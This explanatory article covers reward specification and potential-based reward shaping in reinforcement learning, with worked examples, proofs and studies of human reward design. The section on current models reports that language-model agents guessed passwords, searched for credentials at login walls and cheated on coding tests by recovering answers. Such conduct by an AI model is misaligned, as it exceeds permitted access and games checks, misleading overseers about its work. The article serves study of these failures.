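# Reward shaping, transfer, imitation and inverse reinforcement learning: how researchers tried to avoid hand-written reward functions before 2019

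## What is the reward specification problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road. After each action it receives a number, the reward, calculated by a rule called the reward function. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward. Nobody shows the agent which actions are right, so the designer has to express the goal through the reward function.

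The reward specification problem is the difficulty of giving an agent a reward function that, when maximised, produces the behaviour the designer wants. People are bad at writing these functions, including people who do it professionally. Up to 2018, researchers tried to reduce or avoid the writing by adding hints, reusing what an agent had learned on earlier tasks, recording people doing the task, and collecting people's judgements of the agent's attempts. Each method still relies on some source of information about the task, and that source can be wrong.

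### States, actions and rewards

Most of the field uses one model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return from rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected return.

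A robot moves around a room of nine cells, arranged three by three. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and its charger is in the top-right cell. The states are the cells, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Moves are deterministic, so each transition probability is 0 or 1, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. Entering the charger's cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other steps give a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

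The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. An optimal policy has the highest V that any policy can reach, in every state at once, and for such a policy two equations hold:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over the possible next states s′

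V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In the room, the two cells beside the charger have V = 1. Cells two moves away have 0.9, cells three moves away have 0.81, and the start, four moves away, has 0.729. From the start, Q for "up" is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Q for "left" is lower, 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, because the robot bumps into the wall and wastes a step. "Right" ties with "up", so the room has several optimal policies. If the floor were slippery and one move in five left the robot where it was, the value beside the charger would drop to about 0.976, the solution of V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V.

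### A reward can be too sparse, or it can be wrong

The reward in this room is correct, because a robot that maximises it goes straight to the charger. It is also sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere, so a robot that begins with random moves learns nothing until it happens to reach the charger. This is a minor obstacle in a room of nine cells, where six of the 256 possible four-move sequences, about one in 43, lead directly there. In a room of ten by ten cells, the shortest route takes 18 moves, and a random sequence of that length succeeds about once in 1.4 million tries. Longer routes improve the odds, but the problem still grows quickly with the size of the task.

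Suppose the designer tries to help by adding a reward of 0.2 whenever the robot enters the centre cell. A robot that passes through the centre on its way to the charger now earns 0.18 + 0.729 = 0.909 from the start, but one that steps in and out of the centre forever earns 0.18 / 0.19, or about 0.947. The best policy therefore never charges the battery. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect, which a designer would not notice just by looking at the number.

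A wrong reward is a different problem from a sparse one, though both can look like a robot that does not do its job. When the reward is sparse, the agent has not yet found the behaviour that scores best, so more exploration or computing power may help. If the reward is wrong, more training only makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable, because that behaviour is what scores best. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a way to tell the cases apart by comparing the return of the bad run with the return of the same run after the bad part is edited out. If the bad run scores higher, the reward function is at fault. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the given reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a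 flawed function.

A standard example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is a vacuum-cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. The agent can maximise that score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. Russell and Norvig recommend scoring the result the designer wants in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how the designer thinks the agent should behave.

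OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but it awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race well enough. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

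DeepMind (2020) describes the points the boat earned for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward added to guide learning, like the one that led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles. OpenAI, which trained the boat, describes them as simply the game's score. The difference affects the remedy. If OpenAI is right, there was no correct reward besides the points, and removing them would have left nothing to maximise. The researchers had used the score as a convenient substitute for the intended reward, which is the reward function that would express what they wanted, whether or not anyone could write it down.

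*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows that for almost any imperfect substitute for the real reward function, some change of policy raises the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. The paper calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no such change exists. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a learner is to find a harmful change, and when only a finite set of policies is available, unhackable pairs outside these two cases always exist.

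### How people write rewards in practice

The two difficulties are linked, because researchers usually fix a sparse reward by writing a denser one, and denser rewards are easier to get wrong. Knox and colleagues examined how often this happens in research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

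Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded the agent for ways of driving as well as for outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes, or overtaking. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten studied in detail, and none of the eight separated the rewards for ways of driving from the true reward.

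The next check uses only arithmetic to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

To judge the remaining two, Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk each function tolerates. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

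G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a whole trip. A made-up example shows how lenient an ordinary-looking penalty can be. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, a parked car scores 0, and a crash halfway scores −50, which is 50 for progress minus a penalty of 100. Then p is one third, and driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 10 km per crash. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would rate driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not the standard, but a gap this large would remain even if the estimate were well off.

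Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, since an agent that drives badly and is penalized heavily for each crash may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the acceptable risk is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true weight as the agent improves.

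All eight research teams that explained their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward weights and repeated. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the effects of this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

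Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten agents per function, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The rankings hardly agreed. Agreement between different discount factors was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A function that works well for one learner can therefore fail with another, and a designer who tunes it by watching a single learner cannot detect this.

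Then they gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward function, the algorithm and its settings.

- Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.
- Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better under a standard algorithm.
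- Nearly all (97%) added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain measure of success.

The most common mistake was to grade each state by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

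The participants were mostly students, and a course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify, so the failure rate may overstate how often experienced engineers would fail. The study also used only one toy problem. But the problem was very easy, and the participants knew exactly what success meant, whereas someone designing rewards for driving has no such measure.

### Reward hacking in current models

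Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write software and operate computers, and the same failures occur there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that some training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Guessing common passwords led to reward, so training encouraged guessing. In a separate test with a login wall and no password, every Claude model that Anthropic tried searched for credentials in every run.

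Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training environments. About half rewarded hacking or had loopholes that allowed it, and the company withdrew them from future runs until it could improve them. It had tested new environments before use, but with older and weaker models that could not find the loopholes. Similarly, a reward function designed by trial and error may look sound with today's agent but fail with a more capable one.

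Cheating rates depend heavily on what one counts. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and received reward for it in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments the models shared, each tried to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Rates vary even more between companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

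Sparse rewards probably contribute to this too. In coding tasks, the reward usually depends on passing a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested tried to recover the answer from places such as the project's history, even in an environment that could not leak it. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where honest work is least often rewarded. Gui thinks models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.

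### What a person can supply instead

By the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers had narrowed the options to a short list. A competent overseer could score the agent's behaviour directly, the agent could imitate the overseer, or it could infer a reward function from the overseer's behaviour. OpenAI's post on the boat race also proposed demonstrations and human feedback, along with transfer from similar games, since an agent that had learned many racing games might expect that finishing matters. The post warned that such an expectation can mislead. An agent trained on games where leaving the road carries little penalty may treat leaving a real road as minor.

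The table lists the methods in the order of the sections that follow. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task. A reward model is a learned function that replaces a hand-written reward function.

| What the person supplies | Methods | What the agent gains | How the source can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Reward shaping | Extra reward along the way | The hints pay better than the task |
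| Earlier tasks | Transfer | A head start from past learning | The new task differs where it matters |
| Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations combined with reward | Actions to copy, or evidence of the reward behind them | The demonstrator makes mistakes, or never meets the situations the agent meets |
| A flawed written reward | Inverse reward design | Evidence of the intended reward | The designer's errors do not fit the method's assumptions |
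| Verdicts on behaviour | Reward models | A learned substitute for a written reward | The judge approves of what only looks right |

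## Can hints be added to a reward without changing the best policy?

Rewarding partial progress is a simple way to help an agent with a sparse reward. The idea comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015, *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*). Skinner called this shaping, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted the term. They soon found that shaping rewards can also teach an agent the wrong task.

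### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. The agent received the bicycle's tilt, how that tilt was changing, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, and it learned to balance after about 500 falls on average.

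That punishment doesn't indicate which way to ride, so for the second task Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal, then rode back without being punished.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four places, with the goal just past the last one. Each step along the row, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so going straight to the goal from the first place earns 100 − 3 = 97.

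With a bonus of 3 for every step to the right along the row, the direct ride earns 106. But the agent can also loop by riding two places right and two places left. The four steps subtract 4 from its total and earn 6 in bonuses, so each loop adds 2. After 54 loops the agent has 108, more than the direct ride earns, and it can keep looping to earn more. Raising the reward at the goal doesn't help, because the agent can always gain by delaying its arrival.

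Discounting can hide the mistake. With γ = 0.9, endless laps are worth about 6.6 and the direct ride about 78, so riding directly to the goal is still better. But the robot in the nine-cell room also had γ = 0.9, and a bonus of 0.2 was enough to keep it from its charger.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to success. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

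F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent then trains on R + F instead of R. The theorem is that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, even if the designer chooses the numbers badly.

Without discounting, the potential works like height on a hill. A walker who returns to the starting point has gone down as far as up, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this comparison with potentials and gradients in physics.

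Klassen fixes the problem in the row of four places by giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A step to the right still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step to the left now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The loop totals 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −4, the same as without hints, so circling no longer increases the reward. The direct ride earns 106.

The same repair works with discounting. If the centre of the nine-cell room has a potential of 0.2 and every other cell has a potential of 0, stepping into the centre adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the reward and stepping out subtracts 0.2. The step out comes one move later, so its penalty, discounted to the moment of entry, is 0.18, and the two cancel. A robot that passes through the centre on its way to the charger still earns 0.729 from the start, the same as without the hint, and one that steps in and out forever earns nothing.

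### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof starts from the two equations for optimal values in the previous section. Combined into one, they are known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

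Φ(s) can go inside the sum because the probabilities add up to 1. Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. Writing Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q′(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent with reward R + F. When γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q′ must be the optimal Q for the shaped reward. In any given state, Q′ is lower than Q by Φ(s), and that amount is the same for every action. The action with the highest Q therefore also has the highest Q′. (When γ = 1, the proof also assumes that every run eventually ends.)

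Shaping lowers every policy's value from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), whether or not the policy is optimal. So a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the original one. This matters because trained agents rarely reach the exact optimum. R and R + F therefore rank all policies the same way, which makes them "unhackable" in the sense of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

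A second proof adds up the shaping rewards along a single run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change that term, because it depends only on where the run began.

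### Are potentials the only safe hints?

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy, and neither does adding a difference of potentials. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the extra rewards are not differences of potentials, they can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. Suppose the total is 5 higher on one route. In a task where the other route is better by 4 under the original reward, the hints make the agent choose the worse route.

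A bonus that is not a difference of potentials can still be harmless in some tasks. For example, suppose the robot gets a bonus of 0.1 for entering the centre of the room, with no penalty for leaving. Only bonuses above 0.19 trap the robot, so it still takes a shortest route to the charger, choosing one through the centre when there is one. But if the reward for reaching the charger were 0.5 instead of 1, the limit would fall to 0.095 and the same bonus would trap the robot. A designer who knows the transitions and rewards can check whether a bonus is safe, but one who doesn't needs a potential to guarantee it.

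*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies of one particular task. Potentials can change the reward without changing what the best agent does, which also makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour.

### A potential is a first guess at the values

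Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate for the action taken in s a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where α is the learning rate. The table needs initial values, which are often zeros.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

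For example, a robot steps into and out of the room's centre. The centre's potential stays at 0.2, α is 0.5, and the first learner's table starts at zero.

- Stepping in, the first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.18, so its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.09. The second receives no reward, but the centre's starting value of 0.2 contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and its estimate also rises to 0.09.
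- Stepping back out, the first learner's estimate for leaving drops from 0 to −0.0595. The second learner's drops from 0.2 to 0.1405, which is the same change.

The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state. Two examples are always picking the action with the highest estimate, and doing so except for an occasional random choice. Under such a rule, the two learners behave the same way.

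A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. A bad guess can waste a lot of training time, even though it cannot change which policy is best. For agents that store their values in a table, Wiewiora recommends putting the guess into the table and leaving the reward alone. Shaping may still be useful where the states are continuous.

### Runs that end

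The telescoping sum contains a term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), that disappears only if the run goes on forever. Most training runs stop at a goal or a time limit. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining term can change which policy is best.

In Grześ's example, the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can end the run through either of two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 100, so the second is better. The designer has mistakenly assigned the first exit a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward for the first exit becomes 1,000γ and the reward for the second becomes 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent then prefers the wrong exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

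The fix is to treat the potential as zero wherever a run stops. The exits are then worth 0 and 100 again. The rule also applies to runs that a time limit cuts short, and a state that ends one run can keep its ordinary potential in others. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this only moves the problem back to the states just before the end.

In Klassen's row, the goal has a potential of 9. This doesn't change the best policy because there is only one place to finish and no discounting, so every completed ride gains the same 9. If the goal's potential were zero, the reward for the last step would be 100 − 9 = 91. That would cancel the hints collected along the way, and the direct ride would total 97, as it did without hints.

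### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agent is learning, for instance because a program is estimating it from the agent's experience. Some researchers thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The shaping reward only has to use each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there:

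F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival at s, and t′ is the time of arrival at s′. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and the designer raises it to 8 before the agent leaves. The next shaping reward still subtracts 5, so the potentials cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the guarantee with random potentials that never stopped changing.

Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds in this case, because a starting table cannot include later changes. Two learners with the same experience may then explore differently, although both still converge on an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

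With several agents in the same environment, the guarantee is weaker. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria. But it does change how the agents explore, which can lead them to a better or worse equilibrium than they would have reached without it.

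### Can any advice be turned into a potential?

People often find it easier to give advice about actions than to put numbers on states. "Go right or down" is a natural instruction in a grid with the goal at the bottom right. Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan had made room for such advice in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

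Shaping now lowers Q by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses, taking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Writing advice in this form is still awkward. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, and the agent takes it again there, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets none of the encouragement the expert intended.

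Their 2015 paper offered an automatic translation. The expert writes the advice as an ordinary bonus A(s, a), and the agent learns a second value function, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. Once learned, such a function satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is a shaping reward in the potential-based form, and the right side is the expert's bonus. Φ keeps changing as the agent learns, so Harutyunyan and colleagues extended Devlin and Kudenko's result to cover this Φ. By their calculation, the only correction needed was to add back the value of Φ at the start of training. If Φ started at zero, the agent could ignore the correction and take the action with the highest Q′.

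In experiments on a 20 by 20 grid, an agent that received the advice "right or down" as a plain bonus did worse as training went on, because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that received the translated advice learned much faster than one without advice. The method also beat the alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the proof. Each time the agent chooses an action, it has to add back the current value of Φ, not the value Φ had at the start of training. Once training is under way, Φ reflects the advice and differs between actions, so starting it at zero makes the correction unnecessary only for the first choice.

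The rearranged equation suggests the problem. If the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average, then once Φ has settled, the agent is in effect training on the original reward plus the bonus, which is the same arrangement that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. They gave deliberately bad advice, a bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. If that bonus counts as ordinary reward, an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by finishing or about 1.10 (1 / (1 − 0.09)) by stepping away and back forever. The agent with translated advice did not converge to the optimal policy, even when the researchers made it explore more. The 2015 experiments used helpful advice, so they had not exposed the failure.

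Adding back the current value of Φ restores the guarantee, and the corrected agent found the best route despite the bad advice. But good advice made it learn more slowly than no advice. As training goes on, good advice pushes Φ further below zero for the recommended actions. The agent adds back the latest value of Φ, but its rewards were shaped by earlier values, which were closer to zero, so the correction outweighs the encouragement.

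Their replacement, called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the reversed advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, so the advice influences the agent's early behaviour but has no effect later. The agent still found the best policy when the advice was bad. Good advice made it learn faster than an unadvised agent in the large grid and the pole-balancing task, and slightly faster in the tiny grid.

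The guarantee is easy to obtain because an agent with ξ = 0 is an ordinary learner with no advice. Choosing how quickly to reduce ξ is harder. In the tiny grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several speeds and kept the best for each kind of advice. They phased out the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed that way.

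### Mistakes in the original reward

These guarantees all concern the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. Some of the self-driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined gave a higher return to a crash than to staying parked. Adding a shaping term based on a potential that is zero at the end of each run shifts both returns by the same amount, so the crash still has the higher return.

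DeepMind describes the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward. If that is right, a potential-based version would have removed the boat's gain from circling. OpenAI describes the points as the original reward, in which case no added potential could have made finishing the race score better than circling.

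## When does shaping speed up learning, and who supplies the hints?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent may still take a very long time to find that policy. Because training time is limited, a potential that is a bad first guess at the values can leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested two potentials in their 1999 paper, using a grid without walls. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step, and its moves succeeded 80% of the time. The first potential was the negative of the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A move that works 80% of the time takes 1.25 attempts on average, so a cell ten steps from the goal gets a potential of −12.5, close to its true value. The second potential was half as large, giving the same cell −6.25. Both sped up learning, so a potential can help even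 when its values are far from the true ones.

### How hints reduce the search

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the nine-cell room, the start has a value of 0.729 and the cell above it 0.81. With these values as potentials, moving up from the start earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, while bumping into the wall earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073. Every move along a shortest route earns 0, and every wasted move immediately earns a negative reward. The robot can therefore choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, though a designer who knew these values would not need to train it.

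In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) used the term "reward horizon" for, roughly, the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards separate good choices from bad ones. From the start of the room, the horizon is four moves with the sparse reward and one move with the ideal potential. Laud and DeJong proved that, for an algorithm they designed, learning time depends on the part of the environment that matters within this horizon, not on the size of the whole environment.

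Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measured the benefit differently, by counting the states that a hint lets the agent ignore. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state, and the main assumption is that the true optimal value is never more than β times this estimate:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s, with β at least 1

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, where the optimal value is 0.8. The designer's estimate for the first cell to the left is 0.4, and β is 1.5. Going left can then be worth at most 0.6, so the agent can stop trying it once it has learned where that move leads and how much the other direction is worth. It can also ignore every state reachable only by going left. The remaining states form the "effective state space".

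The result concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the first episode. Over T episodes, regret from the remaining states grows with √T, while regret from the excluded states grows only with log T. Going from 10,000 to a million episodes multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1.5.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states, episodes of fixed length, rewards between 0 and 1, and an agent that already knows the reward function. It also applies to a special algorithm, in which Gupta and colleagues used hints to limit the agent's value estimates and to scale its bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, rather than adding the hints to the reward. Their result therefore explains how prior knowledge can shorten a search, but it does not predict the effect of ordinary potential-based shaping.

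In simulated mazes, hints sped up learning a lot when half the maze was irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The researchers made all these hints by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer normally doesn't have.

### A test with walls and lava

Where such theorems don't apply, the potential has to suit the map. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared several kinds of hint in 160 training runs and preregistered the main comparisons. The agent crosses a 9 by 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava blocks the way except at one opening, whose position varies by map. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of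 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

One group of agents used the negative straight-line distance to the goal as its potential, and a second used the negative length of the shortest walkable path. Both potentials were scaled to equal −1 at the start. A third group received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance shrank but no penalty when it grew, so this bonus was not potential-based. The agents learned with PPO, which trains one neural network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values.

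The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so a higher score means faster or more reliable learning. Each entry is the average of ten runs.

| Extra reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
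| Bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

On the lava maps, agents without hints failed mainly because they could not find the opening. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening and helped with both views, although its advantage over no hints was only just significant for the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit on the lava maps, and on the wall maps with the smaller view it made learning significantly slower than no hints.

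None of the 20 agents with the plain bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two cells can give an agent about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The bicycle example had the same problem, and it recurred here with a modern learning algorithm.

The potentials also made the agent fall into lava more often. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without hints, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. This happens because the potential must be zero wherever a run ends. Every other potential here is negative, so falling into lava raises the potential and is rewarded as if it were progress. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential adds about 0.5 to the reward for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

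Over a whole episode, the hints add up to the same total reward whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training hasn't learned that. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, which didn't help. A lower potential discourages the agent from approaching, but it also raises the shaping reward for falling in. For a real robot, the deaths during training would matter even if the final policy were perfect.

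The successful potential also required the most information. A program computed it from the full map, which the agent never saw, and anyone with that map could have written down the route. The study covers two small tasks and one setting of the algorithm, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

### Why standing still can pay

With the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path agents on the wall maps never learned and went round in loops. All ten agents without hints learned. A possible explanation comes from splitting the shaping reward into two parts:

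γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets measures progress. The other part, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), is added at every step, even if the agent only turns on the spot. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, this term equals −0.01 × −1 = 0.01. An agent that stays that far from the goal for all 324 steps of an episode collects 3.24 from this term, compared with about 0.1 over a successful 20-step run.

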